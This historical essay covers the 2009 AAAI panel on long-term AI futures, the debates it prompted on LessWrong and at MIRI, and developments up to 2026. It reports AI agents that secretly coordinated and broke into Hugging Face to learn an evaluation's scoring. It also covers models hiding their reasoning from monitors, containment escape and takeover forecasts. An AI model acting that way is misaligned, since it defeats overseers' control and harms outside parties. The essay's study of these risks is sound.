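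Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to classify the different kinds. This was sensible, because Good's description covers both a program that rewrites its own code over a weekend, which would leave people almost no time to notice and respond, and a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to machines every year, which would leave them years. Horvitz and Selman expected technical work on such variants to show how likely each one was and what risks it carried.

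They recommended reassurance before that work was done. The control group suggested "outreach and communication" about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". It wanted scientists to explain why they were comfortable and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Scientists can reasonably think an outcome is unlikely and still want to study it. But they should have analysis to support their view before they reassure the public, and some of these panelists thought their field had yet to define what it would be analyzing.

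The panelists also disagreed more than the word "overall" suggests. In *Smart machines*, a New Scientist article from the July briefing in Pasadena, Campbell (2009) reported that they unanimously considered human-level AI possible in principle. Their estimates of its arrival ranged from 20 to 1,000 years away, which put the earliest date at 2029. Most doubted that an intelligence explosion would occur in the foreseeable future, though they accepted that it was theoretically possible. In slides from 2016, Horvitz listed the panel's long-term finding as "Differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence", which suggests a more divided group than the interim report does.

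Some of the differences came from McAllester, who chaired the control group and expected machines to improve themselves. He told a Pittsburgh newspaper that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario", according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a Slate Star Codex post that collected such statements. In a conversation that Computational Complexity reported in 2009, he expected the chain reaction of self-improvement to start before computers could do everything people can, because they would need it to get that far. If he is right, anyone who waits for human-level AI before worrying about self-improvement will have waited too long. He was still addressing AI risk in 2024, when *AI Safety*, his lecture slides for a deep learning course, opened with the public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

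### Crime, privacy, liability and simulated feelings

Tambe's group on shorter-term challenges produced the most concrete findings. It wanted AI researchers to work harder on protecting privacy, for example through methods that let a company personalise a service without learning more about the customer than it needs to. It also wanted more investment in collaboration between people and machines, including "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control". Tambe's office agents had faced this problem when they had to decide whether to ask their users about a meeting or reschedule it themselves. Horvitz and Selman added that machines should be better able to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, so that the person taking over would understand the situation.

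The group's main warning was about malicious use. Horvitz and Selman knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used advanced AI methods maliciously, but they could easily imagine malware that would study a person for a long time and then secretly do something harmful. Campbell described an example the panelists had discussed, a smartphone virus that monitors the phone owner's messages, voice, diary and bank details, then impersonates the owner with little help from the thieves. Tom Mitchell, the panelist from Carnegie Mellon University, said that if researchers could build such a thing, criminals could too.

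Mitchell's remark contains a short argument. Researchers believed they could build such a virus with methods they already had, and criminals can learn the same methods. The co-chairs therefore called for work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts", and did not suggest reassuring the public about malware while waiting for that evidence.

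Waltz's group discussed ethics and law. It considered who should pay when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and whether existing law was adequate for machines that make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or a target for a weapon. It also discussed machines that express feelings they do not have. Horvitz had built a system of this kind, which The New York Times described as asking patients about their symptoms and replying, "Oh no, sorry to hear that," when a mother said her child had diarrhoea. A physician told Horvitz that this was a great idea because physicians had no time for it. The group wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to help study how such systems affect the people who use them.

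Horvitz's 2016 slides add "Learn & represent human values" to the legal and ethical findings. Nothing in the interim report resembles this item or comes as close to the central problem of alignment research. The phrase may reflect what panelists discussed in 2009, or it may be how Horvitz described that discussion seven years later, when many more people were talking about machines and human values.

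### Why were the panelists comfortable?

Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but never set it out. Readers have to piece it together from remarks elsewhere in the interim report and from what panelists said to journalists and others.

The most prominent reason is the slow pace of the field. Near the end of the interim report, the co-chairs mention that AI scientists openly call their progress "somewhat disappointing", given what they had hoped for. Campbell gave a related reason, that in 2009 no project seemed likely to lead to a system that could improve itself. Both were fair descriptions of the field at the time and good reasons to expect nothing dramatic within a few years.

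They are much weaker as reasons for comfort about the long term, which was the panel's subject. The chance of an intelligence explosion by some date T is roughly the product of two probabilities:

P(explosion by T) ≈ P(machines can redesign themselves by T) × P(explosion, given that they can).

Slow progress lowers the first of these probabilities when T is close, but has little effect on it when T is a century away. We learn almost nothing from it about the second probability, the subject of Good's argument. Progress could be slow for 60 years while people do all the research, then speed up once machines do it. To be comfortable about the long term, a panelist would need some reason to think that self-improvement would stall.

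Thomas Dietterich, a panelist from Oregon State University, later argued that limits such as running out of memory would stop a learning system's abilities from growing exponentially, according to *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He had worked on CALO, a personal assistant funded by the US Defense Department's research agency. CALO could run for only about a week before it filled its disks.

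This point addresses the right probability, but it describes the machines of the time. People can buy more memory, and a system able to redesign itself might find a better way to decide what to keep. Dietterich mentioned that hardly anyone was studying how machines should forget, so the limit may have lasted because so few people had worked on it. Dietterich did not rule out a chain reaction, but saw no evidence that one was likely.

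Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, also objected to comparing an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, as if researchers were accumulating a substance called "Smartonium" that would explode once there was enough of it. The objection works against the idea that the internet might wake up by itself, which the panel also rejected. It doesn't apply to Good's argument, because he described a machine that does engineering. In the video *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz again dismissed the fear of a sudden intelligence explosion and directed attention to self-driving cars and surgical robots, where a mistake can kill someone.

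### The comparison with 1975

The choice of Asilomar invited a comparison with the biologists who met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, the splicing of genetic material from one organism into another. They had already halted certain experiments because they feared biological hazards, and their meeting led to guidelines under which the work could resume. Horvitz and Selman wanted to write a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists', but said "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had to deal urgently with a fast-moving technique, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

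The contrast supports the view that AI researchers had no reason to stop work in 2009, since nobody could point to an experiment that was about to go wrong, but it doesn't justify scepticism about loss of control in general. The co-chairs also listed less reassuring developments, including faster deployment of AI in the real world, growing reliance on automation, and toolkits that gave many more developers access to sophisticated methods. Campbell noted another difference that makes the AI researchers' position look less comfortable. Genetic engineering had no practical applications in 1975, while AI was already helping lifeguards spot drowning swimmers and drivers choose their routes.

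Selman returned to the comparison with the biologists about five years after the panel. The biologists' experiments put researchers and the public at immediate risk, and physical containment greatly reduced that risk. Selman thought that AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, because driverless cars and automated trading also need autonomous systems. The AI researchers' problem was therefore less urgent but harder to contain. If a technology becomes harder to restrict as it spreads, having plenty of time is a reason to start early. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, made a similar point about public opinion, telling the New York Times that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food.

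### Arel, Vinge and Hibbard reply

Itamar Arel's reply to the interim report addressed the argument from slow progress. In AAAI's 2012 reprint, Arel said the panel's findings reflected "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough, and argued that people who have not seen one tend to judge AI by existing narrow systems. Arel thought a breakthrough might still come soon and that the average pace of past progress would not predict it. Arel expected it to come from brain-inspired methods such as deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks. This was a good guess, although deep learning's later success does not prove that its resemblance to the brain was the reason.

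Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and to work out what would follow. They would need to ask how long people could control the machines' development, how the machines would behave, given that human-level intelligence need not be human-like, and how anyone could keep the technology from adversaries. Arel wrote that simply dismissing such scenarios might turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

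Vernor Vinge, whose idea of a singularity the panel had doubted, responded much more mildly. He listed points of agreement, among them the importance of better software and hardware for collaboration, which he called the most important measure for a good outcome, along with continued discussion. He also thought that, unlike with climate change, nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. He didn't defend the likelihood of a singularity or attack the panel's doubts, but since he wrote only about points of agreement, we can't infer that he found the rest of the report convincing.

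Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin had a different complaint. His 2010 paper, *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, quoted the panel's recommendation of outreach as an example of those voices. He accepted that people might keep control of intelligent machines, but asked which people would have that control. He argued that machines that faithfully serve their owners could still cause mass unemployment, invade privacy and give dictators armies that nobody could resist. The panel had covered privacy and hostile governments. Its interim report does not mention unemployment, although the New York Times had reported that the scientists considered job losses a legitimate concern.

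### A calmer report than the newspapers'

The first newspaper accounts gave a much more anxious picture. Markoff's article described the scientists as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and as debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. Its photograph showed a robot plugging itself into a wall socket, with the caption "Servant now, master later?" Later in the article, Markoff reported that the scientists thought anything like HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, was a long way off, and that they generally discounted a highly centralised superintelligence. They did agree that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (Arlidge, 2009), a Times Online story, went much further, reporting that scientists were so worried in private that they had held "a secret meeting to discuss limiting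 their research".

The meeting was private but hardly secret, since panelists had discussed it at IJCAI three weeks before Arlidge's story. The claim about limits is better supported. AAAI had asked the panel to consider research guidelines, and Horvitz told Markoff that some research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory. Horvitz's 2016 slides list "Research guidelines, relevance of containment" among the findings, but the interim report mentions neither guidelines nor containment. The press exaggerated how frightened the panelists were, but it recorded a topic that the co-chairs left out when they wrote up the results in August. They may have omitted it to calm things down after the headlines, but they gave no explanation.

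The New York Times reported that the meeting had changed Mitchell's thinking. He said he had arrived "very optimistic about the future of A.I." and convinced that Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who feared intelligent machines, were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to be "more outspoken about these issues", and the issue he went on to name was "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". He did not say that he had changed his mind about Kurzweil's or Joy's predictions, though out of context his remarks, too, could be mistaken for a conversion to Joy's fears. The meeting seems to have moved him towards the concerns of Tambe's group, as the interim report recommended for everybody.

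### The final report

AAAI appears never to have published a full report, which might have resolved much of this. When Muehlhauser asked Diana Spears about a follow-up in 2014, she replied that she had not heard of any. She remembered "a fabulous panel" that had made AI researchers more aware of the issues. Dietterich was less enthusiastic. He told GiveWell that April that the meeting had been interesting but "did not produce many concrete results".

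In 2026, AAAI still had a web page for the panel. It linked to the New York Times article, the slides from the Pasadena briefing and a document labelled "Report from the Panel Chairs", which is the interim report, though the label omits the word "interim". The page still used the future tense for what the committee "will address in their report". A private draft could exist, but a member of the panel had heard of no final report five years later, and AAAI, which commissioned it, listed none after 17. Most likely, nobody finished it. The outreach that the panel recommended therefore never had the document it most needed, an explanation of why the scientists were comfortable.

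### The warnings that came true

The panel's best forecast was about crime. CyberScoop (November 2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September, as attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Tambe's group on the panel had imagined malware that would itself study a victim, whereas these attackers direct general-purpose AI models from outside. The centre said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen, which supports the panel's advice to invest in defences before the criminals arrived.

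The ethical and legal findings have held up too. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Waltz's group had asked who is liable for costly behaviour that nobody foresaw, and this case may depend on whether somebody should have foreseen the attack. As for machines that appear to care, Character.AI, which let users talk to artificial companions, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Futurism, October 2026).

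The panel's research recommendations look just as sensible, though researchers have only partly carried them out. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries, a scale no one on the panel could have attempted. But the proofs are about ordinary programs and do not establish how an AI model such as Claude will behave. The panel also wanted machines that could explain themselves to the people in charge of them. People need this much more in 2026 than they did in 2009, but the trend is in the wrong direction. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what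 their reasoning shows when asked to.

### Loss of control and self-improvement in 2026

The attack behind California's lawsuit is also the clearest test of the panel's scepticism about control. In July 2026 OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of many agents, which it had supposedly isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

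Whether this refutes the panel depends on what "large-scale" meant, which the interim report does not define. People lost control of hundreds of agents at once, but not permanently. The agents were trying to understand a test better, much as Weld and Etzioni's softbot tried to free disk space, and they did harm along the way. The incident is a serious case of the "unexpected outcomes" the panel wanted to minimise, but it falls short of the takeover the panel doubted. Some specialists now consider that takeover likely enough to plan for. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

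The incident also weakens the comparison with 1975. Containment worked for the biologists because microbes do not try to escape the laboratory, but an agent pursuing a goal may find that escaping helps it reach that goal, as Omohundro's argument about useful intermediate aims implies.

One of the panel's arguments about self-improvement was that no project might lead to systems that improve themselves. This no longer holds, because the leading companies use AI to develop AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this will soon become decisive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that all its authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, earlier than any panelist's date for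 human-level AI. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the prospect seriously enough to want a law on it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next.

The speed-up may not become an intelligence explosion, because the gains may shrink. Epoch AI (November 2026), a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, it reported that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. People will remain a bottleneck for some time if AI research depends on this kind of judgement,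 but that bottleneck may already be disappearing if the research depends mostly on writing code and running many experiments.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect slower effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argued that the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the machines can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier made the case for slow diffusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, noting that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical and that a disruptive technology may require firms to reorganise and societies to revise their norms and laws.

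The reasoning here differs from the panel's, even if the position looks similar. The panelists were comfortable partly because AI was improving slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect it to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that everything around it changes slowly. Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and schools. It is weaker inside AI companies, where the people who build a tool can start using it the same day. The dispute about an intelligence explosion is mostly about what happens inside those companies.

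### What the panel could have known

The panelists can't be blamed for failing to predict deep learning. Selman recalled that the main ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and that many researchers had moved on to other methods. Machine perception then began to work, and many AI researchers changed their minds about the pace of the field within five years. Horvitz's 2016 slides, however, list "Be ready for jump in ML [machine learning] competency" among the panel's short-term findings. If panelists said this in 2009, the co-chairs omitted from the interim report the one remark that would have undercut its main reason for reassurance.

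It was also reasonable in 2009 to think an intelligence explosion was unlikely in the near future, to prioritise malware over superintelligence for the next few years, and to see no need for a moratorium. These judgments didn't depend on correctly predicting the state of AI in 2026. Scepticism about an explosion may turn out to be correct, but not because AI progress is slow.

The panel's avoidable mistake was to recommend reassurance about the long term based on evidence about the short term. Its members disagreed by a factor of 50 about when human-level AI would arrive, some thought researchers still had to define the central concept, and the chair of the responsible group expected self-improving machines and thought them dangerous. A careful summary would have been that most panelists doubted the radical outcomes but did not know. Horvitz set a better standard in the 2014 memo for the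 Stanford study that followed the panel, one that required research before reassurance. He wrote that studies could reduce people's anxieties by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or by providing guidance on how to make them less likely.

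## How did early alignment researchers respond to the panel?

The co-chairs had announced that AI scientists were comfortable about the long term, without explaining why. People around the Singularity Institute were not comfortable, and some of them wanted an explanation. Between 2009 and mid-2014, they argued about the interim report on a forum, one reader wrote to a panelist, and the institute, by then renamed MIRI, interviewed another panelist. There is good evidence that early alignment researchers knew of the panel, a little that they used its report in their own writing, and none that it changed what they worked on.

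### Hanson and Yudkowsky argue about experts

Most of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. In November 2009, readers posted questions for him in a thread called *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Robin Hanson asked why most academic experts in overlapping fields who had considered Yudkowsky's main arguments did not accept his main claims.

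Yudkowsky replied by asking who besides Hanson had considered the arguments. Hanson was thinking of private conversations with researchers in AI and economic growth, and did not want to name anyone in public. Yudkowsky could think only of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues, though he later added Omohundro and the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman. So Hanson offered the AAAI panel as an example. Hanson wrote that some of its members had surely considered the arguments to some degree, and that Yudkowsky could discuss why they disagreed.

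Three months after the co-chairs published their findings, Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered a question about them with "Haven't particularly looked at that." He thought others at the institute had, and expected they would have told him about any serious or new analysis.

He said he would have been impressed by critics who broke the problem into parts and argued about each one. If the panelists had compared his account of an intelligence explosion with a different feedback cycle and shown that the alternative fitted the historical evidence equally well, he would have taken notice, whether or not they had read his work. He praised the philosopher David Chalmers for taking this approach in a recent talk at the Singularity Summit. He expected only "snap consideration and snap judgment" from most academics.

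Hanson then quoted AAAI's August interim report, in which the co-chairs described reviewing earlier writing on computers that design more intelligent computers. Hanson thought anyone who had done this reading must have considered that a system's rate of improvement might depend on its intelligence. Yudkowsky saw no arguments listed. He thought highly of Horvitz but believed academics had "every status incentive to dismiss the silly".

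Yudkowsky was right that the document contains conclusions and very little reasoning. But a short summary is poor evidence of how carefully 25 people thought over several months. He acknowledged that his low opinion of their analysis was a starting assumption, which he would drop on seeing the actual analysis, but he was unwilling to ask for it.

### Who should have contacted whom?

Hanson's main complaint, in the *Less Wrong Q&A* thread, was that Yudkowsky had not written up his key arguments compactly in the usual academic style and submitted them to standard journals, or asked any panelist for their reasons. To Hanson, it looked like a contest over status in which each side waited for the other to approach it, so the conversation never began.

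Yudkowsky called this "slightly silly". He said that if Horvitz came to him with questions, he would refer Horvitz to a chapter he had written for one of Bostrom's books, then take the time to organise his blog debate with Hanson into a readable sequence. But he didn't expect senior AI researchers to pay attention to him unless he made a "HUGE amount of effort", and probably not even then. A commenter called mormon2 objected that no academic would read so much blog material for answers that belonged in a published paper, and that the institute had neither the people nor the money to build a friendly AI without academic help. Yudkowsky replied only that the objection revealed an "utter difference of working assumptions".

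Yudkowsky had, however, talked a little with Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook. By his account, Norvig was mostly interested in how to specify what a friendly AI should do, and he didn't think they had discussed sudden self-improvement much. This was only one conversation, but it suggests that the two communities could have started with the easier question of how to state a goal or a limit so that a machine follows it. Weld, Etzioni, Gordon and Tambe had all worked on that question. Hanson and Yudkowsky were instead arguing about the panel's view of the intelligence explosion, the subject on which panel members were least likely to agree with the institute.

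The commenter komponisto attributed most of the disagreement to ignorance, because academics who came into contact with Yudkowsky, such as Hanson, Chalmers and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, tended to take him seriously. However, academics who choose to engage with an unusual idea are more likely than others to be sympathetic to it. Another commenter, timtyler, suspected that the panelists wanted to protect their funding from talk of catastrophe. He also suspected the Singularity Institute's motives, since frightened people give money. Michael Vassar of the institute asked him how many people he imagined were getting rich from it.

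One reader asked whether the report would mention panelists who found an intelligence explosion plausible if they were in the minority. JoshuaFox suggested talking with some of the panelists, in public or in private.

### What the disagreement was worth as evidence

Hanson also had a theoretical reason for bringing up the panel. He had written about the rationality of disagreement, a subject that starts from a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Suppose two people begin with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things. Let q₁ be the probability that one of them now gives to some event, and q₂ the probability that the other gives to it. If both numbers are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then

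q₁ = q₂.

Two perfectly rational people of this kind cannot agree to disagree, because each treats the other's estimate as evidence. Hanson thought the lesson also applied to real people, who are not perfectly rational. On this view, Yudkowsky should have counted the panel's scepticism as evidence against his view, even without knowing the reasons behind it.

Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but thought its conditions were nowhere near met. He had tried exchanging and updating probabilities with Vassar and a few other people. He assumed that the panelists did not know his arguments and had "no idea I exist". He thought that copying the agreement of two ideal reasoners would not make him more like one of them, and he preferred the older scientific habit of "demanding that Authority show its work".

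Hanson's approach was harder to use because the panel's co-chairs published no probabilities. "Overall skepticism" could describe someone who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion this century at one in five or at one in a million. Somebody in Yudkowsky's position should move towards the panelists' view in either case, but could not tell how far. Hanson had the better argument about manners and effort, since Yudkowsky was dismissing a report he had not studied. Both were guessing about what had happened at Asilomar, although several people who had been there could have told them.

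Hanson continued the dispute on his own blog in *Contrarian Excuses*. He said a recent argument with Yudkowsky, apparently this one, had inspired the post. He wrote that contrarian views are less accurate on average than standard ones, so honest contrarians should point to signs that an outsider can check. His list of excuses included "We've More Detail Than Critics" and "Few Who Study Us Disagree", which resemble what Yudkowsky and komponisto had told him. The post continues the general argument but does not mention the panel, Hanson's earlier example of experts who disagreed with Yudkowsky.

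### A reader writes to McAllester

LessWrong users soon forgot the example too. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the panel at length on the forum six months before a reader posted the passages about scepticism and public outreach in an open thread in May 2010. The reader had just found them through Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. "Don't know how we missed this when it happened," the reader wrote, adding that the panel seemed to have published nothing to justify its position. The machine ethics researchers Wallach and Allen had responded sooner, listing all the panelists on their blog on 28 July 2009, three days after the New York Times article.

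The same thing happened eight months later. Paul Crowley (2011), in *Open Thread, January 2011*, asked for help because someone wanted to know what mainstream researchers thought of AI risk. He vaguely remembered a conference report saying that some people saw a risk from powerful AI but that there wasn't one. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, found the link and pointed out that Crowley had once posted it himself. Crowley was impressed at having forgotten "something I myself re-posted", so he probably wrote the 2010 comment as well. He also remembered the report as much blunter than it was.

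Crowley then followed JoshuaFox's suggestion and emailed David McAllester, who had chaired the focus group on control, to ask about progress in "sharing the rationale" for the scientists' comfort. McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades. "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen," he added.

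This short email would have improved the 2009 argument a good deal. Yudkowsky had assumed that the panelists made snap judgments, but the person in charge of the relevant group had a considered view and shared the institute's main premise. Hanson had treated the panelists as experts who disagreed with Yudkowsky. Many of them did, but the reader who wondered whether the report had left out a minority view was right. There was already a clue in the 2009 thread, where timtyler had linked to a Pittsburgh newspaper's story about the panel, probably the one in which McAllester called self-improving machines incredibly dangerous, and had remarked that it didn't sound much better than the first time around.

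McAllester would have been an awkward ally because he hoped to bring about the chain reaction that people at the institute feared would go badly unless someone first solved the problem of Friendly AI. Still, he had answered a stranger's email candidly and let the stranger publish the reply, which was more than Yudkowsky had expected from senior researchers.

In reply to Crowley, timtyler quoted an interview in which Horvitz compared expecting a virtual receptionist to develop into something that takes over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. Asked whether this made the singularity ridiculous, Horvitz said no, and that he had "mixed feelings". Horvitz, who convened the panel, and McAllester, who chaired its control group, had therefore both sounded less dismissive in their own words than in the joint summary. Few LessWrong readers seem to have cared. Nobody in the thread suggested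 writing to McAllester again, and Crowley's comment about him received three points from other users, compared with 26 for a member's announcement on the same page that he had signed up to have his body frozen after death.

### The report in books and essays

Bill Hibbard argued against the panel's report in a 2010 article, which grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as experts who were trying to calm the public. The co-chairs would probably have objected to this grouping, since they had used Kurzweil as their example of a utopian. But Hibbard accepted the panel's view that machines would remain under human control, so he did not defend the Singularity Institute's position. He wanted a public debate about what would happen to legal rights and social mobility once people could buy larger minds.

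The report became easier to find and cite in 2012, when *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted it as a chapter. The book also included two chapters that Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, had written with colleagues. The two people who replied to the AAAI chapter, Itamar Arel and Vernor Vinge, were not from the institute, so the book had no detailed answer from the people who disagreed most with the panel.

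Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of responses to AI risk and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), two longer works from this period, are the obvious places to look for a more substantial use of the report. Either might cite it as a claim to rebut or as proof that established researchers had looked into the question.

Muehlhauser had a good opportunity to use the panel this way in his 2014 post *Is my view contrarian?*, which opens with the passage about contrarians from Hanson's post. Muehlhauser believed that the long-term effect of artificial general intelligence would most likely be extremely bad, and wondered whether experts disagreed. He cited a forthcoming survey of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, which suggested that his view differed somewhat from theirs. But he questioned whether they were the right experts, because in his experience AI researchers knew a lot about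 current methods and usually hadn't thought or read much about long-term effects.

Muehlhauser considered asking specialists in those effects instead, but they had no standard credential and no special record of accurate forecasts, and he worried that they were self-selected. A commenter took this last worry further, arguing that people who don't believe in dangerous AI are unlikely to spend their careers studying it, so a poll of the specialists would mostly reach believers. The commenter concluded that Muehlhauser should not rule out the opinions of AI experts in general.

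The panel came closer than either group to what Muehlhauser needed. Its members were accomplished AI researchers who had not built careers on AI risk, and they had spent months reading and talking about the long term. Muehlhauser's post does not mention the panel, although he had seen its interim report by the time he interviewed Spears that year. He may have preferred the survey because it offered numbers. Yet he knew that such numbers can be unstable, and gave the example of two physics polls. At a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum mechanics, 42% of those polled expected a working and useful quantum computer in 10 to 25 years. At another conference two years later, only 22% did. A final report could have given him the panelists' reasons for their views, which a poll could not.

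### MIRI interviews Spears

The closest contact between safe-agent work and alignment research in these years was Muehlhauser's written interview with Diana Spears, published in 2014. It opened with a long quotation from her 2006 publication on verifying agents that learn, so MIRI had read her technical work and did not know her only as a panel member. His early questions seem meant to find out whether her method could be useful. He asked what incremental reverification meant, what kinds of agents and safety properties she had tried it on, who had built on it since 2006, and what the next steps might be.

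He also asked which AI components her verified code included, such as planning algorithms or machine learning. Spears replied that she verified the agent's plan. Her proof therefore did not cover the evolutionary algorithm that changed the plan. This is sensible for a planetary rover, because the plan determines what the rover does. But MIRI cared most about the learning procedure, because a machine that improves itself could rewrite that procedure too.

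Muehlhauser then asked whether progress in making systems more autonomous would outpace progress in making them safe. Spears thought this was already happening, especially in commercial products outside transport. She expected companies to do little without regulation and wanted rules in place before any disaster. She proposed that a member of the US president's council of science advisers study the subject and consult AI researchers, safety engineers, lawyers and security experts.

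One of Spears's technical suggestions came close to MIRI's concerns. She said autonomous devices should have monitors and safety shutoffs, and that engineers should keep these separate from the control system and off the internet so that attackers could not tamper with them. Omohundro had argued six years earlier that the machine itself may have a reason to interfere with its off switch. Muehlhauser did not ask Spears whether this separation would withstand an agent trying to defeat it, a question that could have connected the two lines of work.

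Spears brought up the panel, and Muehlhauser asked only whether a final report would follow the interim one. Spears had been at Asilomar and might have been able to tell him which safe-agent papers the panel had reviewed, or why her colleagues felt comfortable. Crowley had asked McAllester why they felt comfortable three years earlier.

Spears did give MIRI a reading list, which showed how far her research had already spread. Engineers at Honeywell had been building on her incremental checking since 2005, and researchers at Michigan State University and in Italy were working on related problems. Another panelist, Thomas Dietterich, had given a talk in 2006 on the research problems of adaptive systems in use. All of this work was in aerospace, software engineering and mainstream machine learning, and she named no one associated with the Singularity Institute. She called safe adaptation "low-hanging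 fruit" and said that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and other funders had told her they wanted to support it. This was a fairly open invitation, but it seems to have led to no joint paper or project with MIRI.

### Why MIRI started elsewhere

Muehlhauser interviewed other specialists in verification and security around the same time. Gerwin Klein, who had led the proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification, told him that anything that makes a system easier for people to think about also helps them verify it. Roger Schell, a veteran of computer security, described cases in which research on a threat had proved useful long before the threat was common. MIRI used both interviews in its public case for starting work on advanced AI early. It took a general principle and some encouraging precedents from them, but left the proof techniques to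 specialists.

In 2014 MIRI divided safety research into checking that a system meets its specification and working out what the specification should be. It considered the two complementary but chose to put most of its own effort into the second, which meant opening new mathematical questions instead of building on the formal verification literature. Far fewer people were working on those questions, and MIRI hoped that answers about idealised agents would apply to many possible designs.

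MIRI also thought that very capable systems would be dangerous in a way that ordinary software is not, because a system that understands its programmers well enough may choose actions to look safe during an inspection. Gordon's rovers could break a rule after learning something new, but they had no model of the engineers who checked their plans, so they could not mislead them.

MIRI's writing that year even cited Weld and Etzioni. It credited them with the norm "don't let humans come to harm" and used it as an example of a rule that people learn quickly because so much of what it requires is already built into the human brain. That wording covers harm through inaction, which Weld and Etzioni had deliberately left out of their planner. So MIRI knew of the oldest paper in the series, but cited it to show how hard the problem was, without discussing its partial solution.

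## What reached the later research agendas?

The panel's questions reached later research agendas, but little of its members' technical work on safe agents did. Discussion of the questions continued in a session at IJCAI in 2013 and in a study that Horvitz proposed to Stanford University in 2014. Around the same time, three documents set out research agendas for keeping advanced AI safe. All three quote the same warning by Weld and Etzioni, but none describes the constraints the two researchers proposed.

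### Another session at IJCAI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, organised and chaired the 2013 session, "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" He had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig, but had not served on Horvitz's panel. Bryson (2013), one of the speakers, described the session in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. The other speakers were Russell, the former AAAI president Henry Kautz, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sebastian Thrun, the only one of the five who had served on Horvitz's panel.

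Each speaker had at most ten minutes, which left about 45 for discussion. They argued about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence. One of the optimists on stage remarked that past catastrophes had wiped out only some groups, and Bryson replied, "Groups are getting bigger." Someone in the audience asked what the speakers recommended. As Bryson remembered it, Russell wanted AI researchers to organise as scientists had over biological weapons, and to do better than the physicists had. Thrun was "extremely optimistic" and seemed mainly to want people not to be afraid.

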